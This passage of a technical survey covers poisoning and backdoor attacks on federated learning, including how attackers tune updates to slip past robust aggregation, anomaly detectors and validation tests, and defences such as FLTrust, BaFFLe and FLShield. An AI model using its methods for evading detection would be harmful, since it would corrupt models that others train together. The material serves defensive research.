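An attacker who knows the rule can look for the most harmful updates that the rule will accept. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, were the first to do this systematically. For each parameter, let s be +1 if the model would have increased it this round without an attack, and −1 if it would have decreased it. Let w be the global model that the server would have computed without the attack, and w′ the one it computes with it. The attacker chooses its updates to maximise

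s · (w − w′)

summed over all parameters. This is the total distance by which the attack holds the parameters back or pushes them the wrong way. The constraint is that w′ must be what the rule really produces from the honest and malicious updates together.

Against the median and the trimmed mean, an attacker's best choice is any value just outside the honest range, on the side opposite to the direction of the honest updates. A more extreme value has no greater effect, because these rules ignore how extreme a value is. In the example above, two malicious values of 0.01 would have had the same effect as −0.20. Malicious values do harm by taking places at one end of the ranking, which makes the rule discard honest values at the other end.

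This achieves little when honest clients agree. Suppose instead that their updates are −0.35, −0.20, −0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, which still average 0.05, and that two malicious clients send −0.40 each. The trimmed mean drops those two values and the two highest honest ones, giving −0.058. The median is −0.05. Both move the model in the wrong direction, and the trimmed mean does more damage than the plain average, which would be −0.04.

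Malicious clients attack Krum by sending nearly identical updates. Each of these updates has close neighbours, so it can be further from the honest clients' updates than a lone attacker's could be and still be selected. If Krum selects one, that update becomes the new global model.

Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, all taking part in every round. They gave the defender an advantage that real servers lack, by telling it the exact number of malicious clients. The table gives the final error rates of neural networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer:

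| Data and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Altered updates, attacker sees only its own clients | Altered updates, attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Digits, median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| Tissue, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| Tissue, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| Tissue, median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

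Label flipping did some damage, especially on the tissue images, but altered updates did more in every row. The attack was almost as effective when the attacker saw only its own clients. These results are consistent with the mathematical guarantees for the rules, which bound the error only up to an unstated constant. Fang and colleagues point out that this constant can make a large difference in practice.

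Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, simplified the search and made it stronger. The attacker starts from an estimate of the honest average h, fixes a harmful direction p, and goes as far in that direction as the rule will tolerate:

u = h + γ · p, with γ as large as possible

An attacker that does not know the aggregation rule can instead use the spread of the honest updates. The min-max attack keeps each malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A rule that rejects distant updates would then risk rejecting honest ones too. Keeping the rule secret is weak protection. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, this kind of attack cut accuracy by 44.5 percentage points without knowledge of the rule and by 45.6 with it. The attack by Fang and colleagues cut accuracy by 11.8 points.

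Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already applied the same idea to backdoors. Their attacker trains its model to minimise

L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

The first term is the error on ordinary and backdoor examples together. The second measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A defender should assume that the attacker can build into its training any check it can run on its own device.

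A better geometric filter helps in some cases. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed one that finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops those that lie furthest along it. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, the worst attack then reduced accuracy by 6.1 points instead of 36.8, even though the tests included an attack designed against the filter. On non-IID handwriting data, they claim a substantial improvement only against attackers who cannot see the honest updates.

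### Why min-max attacks can fail in practice

In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments, each client computed a single gradient per round and sent it to the server. Real clients usually train for several epochs (passes through their data) before sending an update. Zheng and colleagues found that min-max attacks do little harm when clients train this way, even if the server has no defence.

They explain this by rewriting the attack. The usual harmful direction is the exact opposite of the honest average, scaled to length 1, which is p = −h/‖h‖. Substituting this gives

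u = h − γ · h/‖h‖ = −(γ/‖h‖ − 1) · h

This is the cancellation attack with a factor of λ = γ/‖h‖ − 1, except that the attacker can't choose the factor freely, because the spread of the honest updates limits γ. When clients trained for five epochs on Purchase-100, λ varied between −1 and 2. At −1, a malicious client sends the honest average. Zheng and colleagues found that the factor had to exceed 2 to be effective, and with eight honest and two malicious clients, cancelling a round takes a factor of 4.

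Geometry may explain why the factor stays small. An update of −4h lies at a distance of 5‖h‖ from the honest average, so an attacker using min-max can send it only if some two honest updates are at least that far apart. Gradients from single batches are noisy and may well be that scattered. Five epochs of training on similar data move all the clients' models a long way in much the same direction, so the average update is long and the scatter is small by comparison. If this explanation is right, the objection should be weaker when clients' data differ greatly. In the Purchase-100 experiment, the researchers divided the data at random.

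Robust aggregation does poorly even if this objection is correct. In the same setting, Zheng and colleagues used the plain cancellation attack with a factor of 5, which does not disguise the malicious updates. On Purchase-100, accuracy fell to 52.1% with the trimmed mean, 37.6% with the median and 14.3% with Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10, all three ended at 10% or 11%, about the same as random guessing. Rounds that happened to contain three or more malicious clients probably contributed to these results. Anyone testing a defence should therefore try both kinds of attack, because min-max may be weak after five local epochs.

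### Attackers who do not communicate

The attacks by Fang and colleagues and by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr work best when the malicious clients share what they know and send matching updates. The more recent *XFED*, by Mouri and colleagues, needs no messages between malicious clients. Each one trains honestly and then pushes its own update in the opposite direction. *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) uses fake clients whose malicious updates stay consistent from one round to the next. Earlier attacks coordinated updates only within a round, so their effects could partly cancel over time.

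Mouri and colleagues compared both with older attacks on six datasets. Here are their results for CIFAR-10, with 50 clients and a malicious share of 20%. The last four columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points, using the stronger of two versions of XFED:

| Aggregation | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Min-max | Fang and colleagues | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 76.5 | 22.1 | 72.2 | 62.4 |
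| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 | 20.5 | 34.6 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 51.2 | 16.0 | 52.4 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 21.9 | 20.6 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 67.5 | 28.4 | not tested | 8.9 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.8 | 7.7 | not tested | 6.1 |

XFED did serious damage to every defence in the table except FLTrust, though PoisonedFL did more damage to the median and the attack by Fang and colleagues did slightly more to the trimmed mean. FLAME, which groups similar updates, discards the outliers, clips the rest and adds noise, did much worse against XFED than the simple median did. Min-max did only 22 points of damage even under plain averaging, where there was no rule to evade. This fits Zheng and colleagues' point that restraining an attack also reduces the damage it does.

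On MNIST, XFED broke five of the newer defences when only 5% of clients were malicious. Mouri and colleagues conclude that Shejwalkar and colleagues were wrong to think plain averaging is enough for real systems. But Mouri and colleagues' MNIST tests used 1% to 30% malicious clients, while the earlier argument was about networks of phones with 0.1% or less, so the new results apply more to small consortia.

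FLTrust resisted the attacks best. The server trains on a small trusted dataset of its own and gives more weight to client updates whose direction is closer to that of its own update. Across the six datasets, no attack by 20% of the clients lowered its accuracy by more than about 12 points. However, the trusted data must be suitable. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the mix of classes in the trusted dataset for the shopping records, accuracy dropped from 73.9% to 61.9%. For servers without suitable data, they recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

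Fang and colleagues had also given the server data, in the form of a validation set. The server computed the global model with and without each update, using a robust rule both times, and removed the updates that most increased the error or the loss. This worked against their attack on the trimmed mean but not against their attack on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then used enormous updates to reduce a model protected by a version of this defence to random guessing. The robust rule had already excluded these updates, so leaving one out made almost no difference, and malicious updates scored about as well as honest ones. Their argument seems to assume that the server averages whatever passes the test, whereas Fang and colleagues describe applying the robust rule again at that point, which should catch such large updates. Either way, the test was weak because it measured only the combined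 model. If the server had added an enormous update to the global model on its own and tested the result, the error would have been obvious.

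## Why validation data the attacker cannot see makes poisoning harder

FLTrust, the defence that held up best in the tests by Mouri and colleagues, checks the clients' updates against a small trusted dataset at the server. Client validation starts from the same idea but uses examples that belong to the clients.

### Trusted data at the server

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a "root dataset" of about 100 clean examples. In each round, the server trains the global model on these examples, as a client would, and obtains its own update u₀. It then gives each client's update uₖ a trust score:

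tₖ = max(0, cos(uₖ, u₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every update to the length of u₀ and averages the results, weighted by trust score.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update u₀ is (3, 4), which has length 5. An honest client that sends (4, 3) gets a trust score of 0.96. A malicious client that sends (−400, −300) gets a score of 0 and has no effect. If it sends (7, −1) instead, it gets 0.48. The server shortens this update to (4.95, −0.71), and the weighted average of the two clients' updates is (4.32, 1.76). The attacker has reduced the change in the second parameter from 3 to 1.76, but only by sending an update that partly agrees with the server's.

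With 20% malicious clients, no untargeted attack on any of six datasets raised FLTrust's error rate more than 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging with no attack. One of these attacks was designed specifically against FLTrust, and the attacker knew every client's update and the server's. The attack used a crude search for harmful updates, trying only 100 random changes per malicious client in each round, and Cao and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist. Still, the result suggests that a good reference update protects a model even when the attacker knows that update.

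The root dataset does not have to be large enough to train a good model. On handwritten digits, a model trained on it alone got 21% of test examples wrong, against 5% with FLTrust. But it does have to resemble the clients' data. To test this on CIFAR-10, the researchers drew more and more of the root dataset from a single class:

| Share of root data from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
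|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate without attack | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% |
| Error rate under the adaptive attack | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |

At 80%, the defence ruins the model even without an attack. The 60% column is more worrying, because an operator would see an error rate of 21% and have little reason to suspect the root data until somebody attacked.

Some operators can collect suitable examples. Google had employees type on Gboard, and almost anyone can label handwritten digits. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, object that a root dataset collected by the server may not represent the diversity of the clients' data. An insider can also poison the root dataset, as can anyone who publishes data on a website the server collects from.

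Several defences generate the missing data. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) builds temporary models from the clients' updates and measures their loss on synthetic examples. *FedFG* (2026) describes two older methods of this kind. In one, the server trains a generative network to produce test data and removes updates that score too low on them. In the other, the global model guides the generation. Synthetic data remove the need to collect real examples, but a generator is unlikely to produce kinds of example that neither the server nor the model has encountered. If the global model guides the generator, an attacker who receives the same model may be able to produce similar test data.

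### Optimising against a known test

A representative validation set can still fail if the attacker has a copy of it, because the attacker can then optimise against the test as it would against an aggregation rule. Let H(θ′) be the harm done by the new model θ′, A(θ′, V) its accuracy on the validation set V, and c the pass mark. The attacker's problem is to

maximise H(θ′) subject to A(θ′, V) ≥ c

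An attacker who has V can calculate the score before sending anything and keep adjusting the model until it passes. The attacker can also train the model to behave correctly only on V. If V consists of 100 pictures, for example, the attacker can train the model on these with correct labels and on all other pictures with wrong ones. A large network can memorise 100 pictures, so the model could score 100% on the test and be useless for anything else.

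An attacker who has never seen V must substitute examples of its own, Vₐ, and leave a margin m for error:

maximise H(θ′) subject to A(θ′, Vₐ) ≥ c + m

An attacker who cannot see the validation examples cannot make the model treat them as a special case. Damage to the model's general accuracy therefore lowers the validation score too, so an attacker who wants to pass has to limit that damage. The attacker also has to estimate the score from its own examples, and must limit the damage further to leave a margin for error. The worse its examples predict the score, the larger this margin has to be.

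### Behaviour, secrecy and variety

Compared with robust aggregation, client validation changes three things at once, and each gives a different kind of protection.

One advantage is that validators test a model's behaviour instead of the geometry of its updates. They can use accuracy on labelled examples to distinguish harmful updates from merely unusual ones, which robust aggregation often cannot do. FLTrust lacks this advantage because it uses its examples only to find a direction. A server that tested accuracy on a public dataset would have it, but the attacker could then optimise against the test.

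Keeping the validation data secret stops the attacker from memorising the answers or computing the exact score in advance. It does not make the test any better at detecting harm. For example, a secret set of 100 cat pictures will not measure how well the model recognises dogs.

Variety across clients helps because validators hold kinds of data that the attacker lacks. Suppose a backdoor has the side effect of reducing the share of trucks that the model recognises from 90% to 75%. An attacker with five pictures of trucks would expect the model to recognise four or five before the change and about four after it, so the attacker cannot detect the drop. A validator with 100 pictures of trucks would expect 90 correct, give or take 3, and would find about 75, so it can detect a drop that the attacker's own tests miss.

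The benefit depends on choosing the right validators. If only 10 of 100 clients have many trucks in their data and the server draws 10 validators at random, a third of the panels will include none of those clients. The same calculation shows that a third of rounds in the running example have no malicious client. Varied data also makes honest validators disagree, because the same model does better on some clients' data than on others'. Kabir and colleagues reduce this disagreement by comparing losses class by class.

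Experiments rarely separate the three effects. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, using attacks adapted to each defence. Limits on the length or direction of updates, most of them set with public data, left the model's accuracy at 12% to 29%. Accuracy checks on clients' private data kept it at 73% or more. However, these checks differed from the limits both in what they measured and in whose data they used. To isolate the effect of secrecy, an experimenter would have to run the same accuracy check twice and show the attacker the validation data in only one of the runs.

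### When the attacker can predict the scores

Secrecy adds least when all clients draw their data from one distribution, since the attacker's own examples are then a fair sample of what the validators hold. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is a. The attacker measures it on m examples of its own and uses the result to predict the score on n examples it has not seen. The typical error of the prediction (its standard deviation) is

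√( a(1 − a) · (1/m + 1/n) )

If a model's accuracy is 80%, the attacker has 500 examples and a single validator has 100, the attacker's prediction of the validator's accuracy score will typically be off by √(0.16 × 0.012), or about 4 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from the small size of the validator's set, so even an attacker who knew the model's true accuracy would typically be off by about 4 points. If ten validators pool their results, giving 1,000 examples, the error falls to about 2 points.

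Suppose the global model is 80% accurate and the server rejects any new model that scores below 75%. With a copy of the validation set, the attacker could aim for exactly 75% and do any amount of damage on inputs the set does not cover. Without a copy, it needs an accuracy of about 78.6% to have a 95% chance of passing the pooled test, so it can lower accuracy by only about 1.4 points. With a single validator, even an honest model at 80% would fail about 9% of the time, so neither the attacker nor an honest client could be 95% sure of passing. Pooling makes the score easier to predict, but it also lets the server set a stricter pass mark without rejecting honest work, and the defender probably gains more from it than the attacker.

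Keeping the validation data secret helps against an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, because the validation score closely follows the true accuracy. It helps much less against a backdoor that does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker can check on its own data that the model still performs well, and if all clients have similar data, the model will also perform well on the validators' data.

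Some researchers build this situation into their tests. Kabir and colleagues assume that the attacker's fake clients have data from the same distribution as the honest clients, and Choi and colleagues give each malicious client a clean dataset from the underlying distribution. These cautious assumptions probably overstate what a stranger with a few invented accounts could know about hospital scans, but they fit an attacker who has taken over an ordinary member.

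### BaFFLe: many validators against one

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) tested whether varied private data make a backdoor harder to hide. In each round, the server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new global model and a series of recently accepted ones. Since these clients need only global models, the method works with secure aggregation.

Each validator uses its own data to compute two error rates for every class. For cars, the first is the share of all its pictures that show a car but are labelled as something else by the model. The second is the share of all its pictures that the model wrongly labels as cars. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per model. The validator then calculates how much each number changed from one model to the next. If it has 450 pictures and the new model mislabels nine more cars than the last one, the first rate for cars rises by 2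 percentage points.

The 20 changes define a point in 20-dimensional space, and each earlier round of training gives another point. Honest training changes the error rates a little in every round, so these points lie close together. A new backdoor is likely to disturb one or two classes and put its point far from the others. The validator measures this with the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The validator objects if the new model's factor is higher than the average for the last few accepted models. If enough validators object (five of ten by default), the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

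The main experiment used CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, 100 clients and ten contributors per round. One malicious client used model replacement to make the global model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. No validator had such pictures, so the defence could detect only the attack's side effects. The model was already more than 90% accurate when the client attacked in rounds 30, 35 and 40 of a 50-round run.

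Andreina and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker, who knew the method and its settings. This attacker trained its model to misclassify only the backdoor pictures among its own data. The adaptive results cover only poisoned models that would have passed the test on the attacker's data. The table shows the share of poisoned models that the defence missed, for three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server:

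| Data held by clients and by server | Attack | Missed by server alone | Missed by ten clients | Missed by clients and server together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | adaptive | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | adaptive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | ordinary | 0 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | adaptive | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

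These figures are weak evidence that private data make adaptive attacks difficult, though the paper treats them as confirmation. A rate of 0.111 is one in nine and 0.333 is three in nine, so each cell probably rests on about nine poisoned models. The stated procedure of three attacks in each of five runs would give 15, and no whole number of misses out of 15 gives a rate of 0.111.

If the count is nine, the server alone missed 6 of 27 adaptive attacks and the ten clients missed 1 of 27. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Clients and server together missed none of the 27, but their true miss rate could still be about 10%. The server's miss rate also showed no consistent trend with the amount of data it had. It missed a third of the adaptive attacks with 1% of the data, none with 5%, and a third with 10%, which looks like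 an effect of the small number of attacks.

The comparison is between one validator and a panel of ten. It does not test secrecy either, because the attacker could not see the server's data or the clients'. When clients held 90% of the data, the server had 10% and the ten clients on the panel had about 9% between them, so the panel did not have more data. If it really did better in that case, the reason may have been the variety of the clients' data, or that ten separate judgements are more reliable than one.

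The evidence that a panel raises fewer false alarms is firmer. With 20 earlier steps for comparison, ten clients wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models, while the server alone rejected 11% to 19%. These rates are consistent with about 140 clean models for each division of the data, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The panel needs five objections to reject a model, so one validator's mistake cannot cause a false alarm by itself, as it can when the server judges alone.

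Other tests in the paper show that detection depends heavily on the settings. On handwritten digits with 3,550 clients, the attacker relabelled a whole class, which is much easier to notice than a striped background. The ten clients caught nearly every attack when they compared the new model with 20 or 30 earlier steps, but missed every attack when they compared it with only 10. The researchers also switched the defence on at round 530 of a new training run, after two early attacks had gone unchecked. Both early backdoors faded, and BaFFLe then missed only one of the later attacks across the two datasets. The researchers did not try the adaptive attack on the digits.

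Sending the series of old models also takes a lot of bandwidth. At 10 megabytes per model, each validator has to download about 200 megabytes, or about 20 if the server compresses the models.

### What repeated decisions give away

A validation set stops being fully secret once it is used. When BaFFLe rejects a model, the server restores the old one, and any client selected for the next round can see this. The attacker learns that its last attempt failed and can try something milder. Choi and colleagues hide the results of their checks from all parties, but everyone still receives the new global model, and an attacker may be able to work out from it whether its update was included.

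The attacker can probably learn the pass mark first. Suppose it knows only that the largest loss the server tolerates is between 0 and 16 points. It tries a loss of 8 points, then 4 or 12 depending on the result, and after four decisions it knows the limit to within 1 point. Random variation in the scores slows the search, but the attacker needs no knowledge of the validation examples. PoisonedFL, the attack by Xie and colleagues, already adjusts the size of its updates according to whether earlier ones succeeded.

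Repeated decisions can also reveal something about the examples themselves. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in ordinary data analysis, where researchers test one model after another on the same held-out data. They simulated a dataset with 10,000 variables and random labels, so no model could be expected to be more than 50% accurate on new data. The analyst kept the variables that seemed to be related to the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier that was over 63% accurate on the held-out data. The test was misleading because the analyst had used the held-out data to choose the variables, even though the classifier was not trained on those data.

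They also proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that a model chosen without any knowledge of the held-out data has a probability β of getting a misleading score. If the person choosing the model has first seen k yes-or-no answers computed from those data, the probability is at most

2ᵏ · β

since k answers can come out in 2ᵏ ways, and each could lead to a different choice of model. Take 1,000 pooled validation examples from one distribution. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), the chance that a model's score is at least 10 points above its true accuracy is at most e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. Each visible decision can double this figure, so after 29 decisions the guarantee is worthless. For an error of 5 points, the starting figure is 1 in 150, and the guarantee is gone after eight decisions.

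The guarantee lasts much longer if the server rarely rejects anything. A hundred decisions can come out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, but if at most three are rejections, there are only 166,751 possibilities. The chance of a 10-point error is then below 1 in 2,900. Dwork and colleagues use this in a method called SparseValidate, which limits the number of failed tests and stops answering when the limit is reached. A federation's operator could do the same by counting rejections and replacing the validation data after a fixed number. Attackers can reach the limit on purpose, since they can cause a rejection in any round that includes one of their clients.

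These are worst-case bounds, and an attacker who has seen 29 decisions cannot necessarily exploit them. The analyst in the simulation had, in effect, about 10,000 answers, one for each variable, whereas a federated run of a few hundred rounds gives an attacker only a few hundred. The attacker would probably work out the pass mark long before learning much about individual examples.

Dwork and colleagues write that before their work, the only known safe approach was to collect fresh held-out data each time. Drawing new validators in every round comes close to that when there are many clients. In BaFFLe's experiment with 3,550 clients and ten validators per round, each client would serve about once in 355 rounds, so most tests would use data that had never influenced a decision. In the running example, a client would serve about once in ten rounds. Over 100 rounds, its data would affect about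 ten decisions, each time as one vote among ten, so information about the data would still leak, but more slowly than if the same validators served in every round.

A group of ten hospitals cannot find new validators, because all ten may have to serve in every round, but it can replace the validation examples. A hospital that admits patients every day can set aside some of its newest records for each stage of training, which also keeps the test up to date as the patients change. Fresh examples protect against an attacker who has learned about the old ones, but they do not hide a pass mark that stays the same.

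## How to set up a validation round

The operator of a validation round has to decide which models to test, which clients should test them, how many examples and what measure to use, and what to do with a model that fails. We assume for now that all validators report honestly, but even then a poor set-up can expose clients' data, miss an attack or discard honest clients' work.

### What to test

Validators can test each client's update separately, averages of several updates, or the new global model. Suppose one of the ten clients in a round is malicious and the test is always correct. If validators test each update by adding it to the old global model, the server discards only the malicious one. If they test five averages of two updates each, the server also discards one honest update. It discards four honest updates if they test two averages of five, and all nine if they test the new global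 model.

Testing the global model, as BaFFLe does, is compatible with secure aggregation. In the running example, however, 67% of rounds include at least one malicious client, so an attacker who poisons every time can waste two-thirds of the rounds even if every poisoned model fails the test. In a group of ten hospitals, one dishonest member can waste every round.

Testing single updates avoids this waste, but it lets validators try to reconstruct the examples behind another client's update. In a model with a single layer, training on one picture changes each pixel's parameter in proportion to (p − y) times the pixel's brightness, and the class's constant term in proportion to (p − y) alone. Dividing each parameter's change by the constant term's change gives the brightness of every pixel, and so the whole picture. This division does not work for updates computed from many examples, but an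 attacker can then use gradient inversion, which adjusts random pictures until they would produce nearly the same update.

Kabir and colleagues tried gradient inversion on CIFAR-10, and gave the attacker the labels and some of the model's internal statistics. They scored how different each reconstruction looked from the original, with 0 meaning identical. For a single client's update, the best score was 0.09 and the mean was 0.46. For the averaged update of a cluster of clients, the best score was 0.48 and the mean was 0.61, and the reconstructed pictures were unrecognisable. The test covered one attack and 50 pictures, with batches of 16 examples because the attack needs small batches. Clients in the main experiments trained with batches of 64, so single updates may leak less in practice than these figures suggest.

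Averages protect clients less if a validator can combine them with something it already knows. In a group of two, a validator that contributed one update can subtract it and obtain the other. Overlapping groups carry a similar risk, since subtracting the sum for clients A and B from the sum for A, B and C gives C's update.

Overlapping groups are still useful, because they can identify an attacker while secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) give an example in *Detect & Score* with five clients in three groups. The first group contains clients 1, 3 and 4, the second contains 2, 4 and 5, and the third contains 1, 4 and 5. If only the first group's average fails the test, the attacker is client 3. If the first and third fail, it is client 1. Each client would produce a different pattern of failures, so three tests can identify a single attacker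 among the five. Two attackers can be mistaken for one, because clients 1 and 2 together make all three groups fail, and so does client 4 alone.

In one study, between one and seven of the 15 clients trained on wrong labels. The server tested the group averages on its own data, though client validators could do the same job. The F1-score for detection is 1 if the server flags every malicious client and no honest one. When the server tested in almost all of the 20 rounds, the best method scored at least 0.97 on CIFAR-10 with IID data and between 0.72 and 0.88 with non-IID data. With a single round of tests on the non-IID data, it scored only 0.50 to 0.73.

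Repeated tests can weaken privacy. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose groups of clients so that nobody can isolate one client's model by combining the averages from a single round. Late in training, though, a client's model hardly changes between rounds, so an observer may be able to isolate it by combining averages from different rounds. They leave this problem for future work.

### Random groups and outside testers

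An early scheme for client validation tests averages of randomly grouped updates. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a federation of 100 clients in which the server draws 50 per round, shuffles their updates and averages them in groups of five to make ten "sub-models". The server sends each sub-model to three validators, and each validator tests three, so the round needs ten validators. For a model of 3.67 megabytes, the 30 downloads total 110 megabytes. Testing all 50 updates separately would take 150 downloads and 550 megabytes.

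No validator receives a sub-model that contains its own update. Otherwise, an attacker could approve its own update, or a validator could subtract its own update to expose someone else's.

Each validator reports, class by class, only whether the sub-model classifies its examples acceptably. If its accuracy is much lower than the current global model's, the validator objects. The server gives a sub-model less weight as objections accumulate. With e validators and r objections, where r is at least 1, the weight is

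c = max(0, 0.5 · (1 − 4(r − 1)²/(e − 2)²))

One objection only halves a sub-model's weight, because a single validator may be mistaken. With three validators, a second objection reduces the weight to 0. With ten validators, the weight falls to 0.50, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.22 over the first four objections, and to 0 at the fifth. In a test with one poisoned sub-model among ten, a weight of 0.75 did not stop the attack, while a weight of 0.5 cut its success rate to about 15%.

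Grouping also disrupts model replacement. The update of 3.00 that moved a model from 0.50 to 0.80 in a round of ten moves the sub-model of a group of five to about 1.10. This overshoots 0.80, so the sub-model probably performs badly and fails the test. An attacker who knows the group size can send 1.50 instead, which puts the sub-model at 0.80 and may get it past the test. But the server then averages it with the other group's sub-model, which is still near 0.50, so the new global model ends up at about 0.65.

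For non-IID data, Zhao and colleagues have each client tell the server which classes it holds enough examples of, say more than 100 pictures of cars, and the server assigns sub-models accordingly. Clients give up some privacy by doing this. A hospital, for example, may not want to disclose that it has many patients with a particular disease.

Validators report on each class separately, so they can detect some targeted attacks that leave overall performance intact. For example, relabelling every handwritten 1 as a 5 would ruin the model's accuracy on 1s. Kabir and colleagues' objection that the scheme cannot detect such attacks is therefore only partly fair.

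A more serious weakness is that random groups make the server discard many honest updates when many clients are malicious. If 10% of clients are malicious, about 58% of groups of five have no malicious members. To remove the five malicious updates in a typical round of 50, the server would also have to discard about 16 honest ones. If 40% are malicious, only 7% of groups have no malicious members.

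### FLShield

Kabir and colleagues designed FLShield for federations in which nearly half the clients may be malicious. The server combines similar updates, rather than random groups of them, into "representative models", so that honest and malicious updates mostly stay separate.

One version sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster. This leaves fewer models to test, which suits large federations. The algorithm limits the number of clusters but sets no minimum size, so an unusual client could end up alone in a cluster, and the cluster's average would be that client's own update. An operator should set a minimum cluster size.

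The other version builds one representative model per client, which takes more computation and suits small federations. For client k it is

Rₖ = θ + 0.25 · uₖ + 0.75 · vₖ

where vₖ is a weighted average of the other clients' updates. The weight of update uⱼ is max(0, cos(uₖ, uⱼ)) / ‖uⱼ‖, so updates that point the opposite way count for nothing, and long ones count for less. Suppose two honest clients send (3, 4) and (4, 3) and two malicious ones send (−3, −4) and (−4, −3). The first honest client's representative model moves the global model by 0.25 · (3, 4) + 0.75 · (4, 3) = (3.75, 3.25), with no malicious contribution. The first malicious client's moves it by (−3.75, −3.25).

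When Kabir and colleagues removed the mixing and had validators test single updates, the defence failed. They explain that a model trained on one client's data generalises poorly to other clients' data, even if the client is honest. Testing single updates would identify the attacker most precisely if the test were perfect, but in this experiment testing mixtures worked better.

A round of FLShield then runs as follows:

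1. Each validator tests the representative models on 10 to 30 examples per class, taken from the 30% of its data that it keeps out of training.
2. For each class, it reports the loss of the old global model minus the loss of the representative model. A positive figure is an improvement.
3. The server estimates missing figures, for validators with too few examples of a class, and removes reports that look unlike the others, in case some validators are lying.
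4. It averages the remaining reports for each model, takes the figure for the worst class as the model's score, and keeps the best-scoring half.
5. It returns to the original updates behind those models, clips them and averages them into the new global model.

The last step uses the original updates because even a good representative model may contain traces of malicious updates. When the researchers averaged the representative models instead, those traces were enough to plant a backdoor.

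The table gives the main results against label flipping with 40% malicious clients, measured as the share of examples from the attacked class that the final model still classified correctly. The last column is for a server that is given a list of the malicious updates and removes exactly those.

| Data and flipped label | No defence | FLAME | FLTrust | FLShield with clusters | FLShield with one model per client | Perfect removal |
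|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, coat to shirt | 36.9% | 42.0% | 59.7% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Digits, 5 to 3 | 64.4% | 78.2% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, car to truck | 50.7% | 48.9% | 57.2% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Loans, current to written off | 47.6% | 82.2% | 89.1% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |

Both versions performed almost as well as perfect removal, or slightly better. Against a cancellation attack on CIFAR-10, FLShield kept overall accuracy at 81%, compared with 80% for FLAME and FLTrust. FLShield's advantage is therefore mainly against attacks on a single class.

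The reported results probably overstate how well FLShield works when rounds are small. On CIFAR-10 the server drew ten clients per round. The version with one model per client keeps five updates, so it must accept at least one malicious update whenever six or more of the ten clients are malicious. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, this happens in about 15% of rounds. Kabir and colleagues report that this version rejected every malicious update, which is possible only if none of the rounds they counted had six or more malicious clients. A real server cannot guarantee that malicious clients will never be the majority, but it can make this less likely by drawing more clients. With 50 per round, malicious clients would outnumber honest ones only about 1% of the time.

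This version may also expose individual updates to validators. A validator that tests all ten representative models has ten different mixtures of the same ten updates. It does not see the mixing weights but may be able to estimate them. If it could work them out, it could recover the separate updates by solving simultaneous equations. Testing gradient inversion on one mixture at a time does not measure this risk.

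### Accuracy, loss, class or rank

Suppose the old global model gives the correct label a probability of 0.70 on every example in ten equally common classes. An honest model, A, raises this to 0.72. A poisoned model, B, raises it to 0.76 for nine classes but lowers it to 0.50 for dogs, with most of the rest going to "cat". Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the measures come out as follows:

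| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Fall in average loss | 0.028 | 0.040 | B |
| Fall in loss for the worst class | 0.028 | −0.336 | A |

Accuracy doesn't reveal the attack because "dog" is still the most probable label for every dog. Average loss includes the higher loss on dogs, but the lower losses on the other nine classes outweigh it. Only the loss for the worst class ranks the honest model first.

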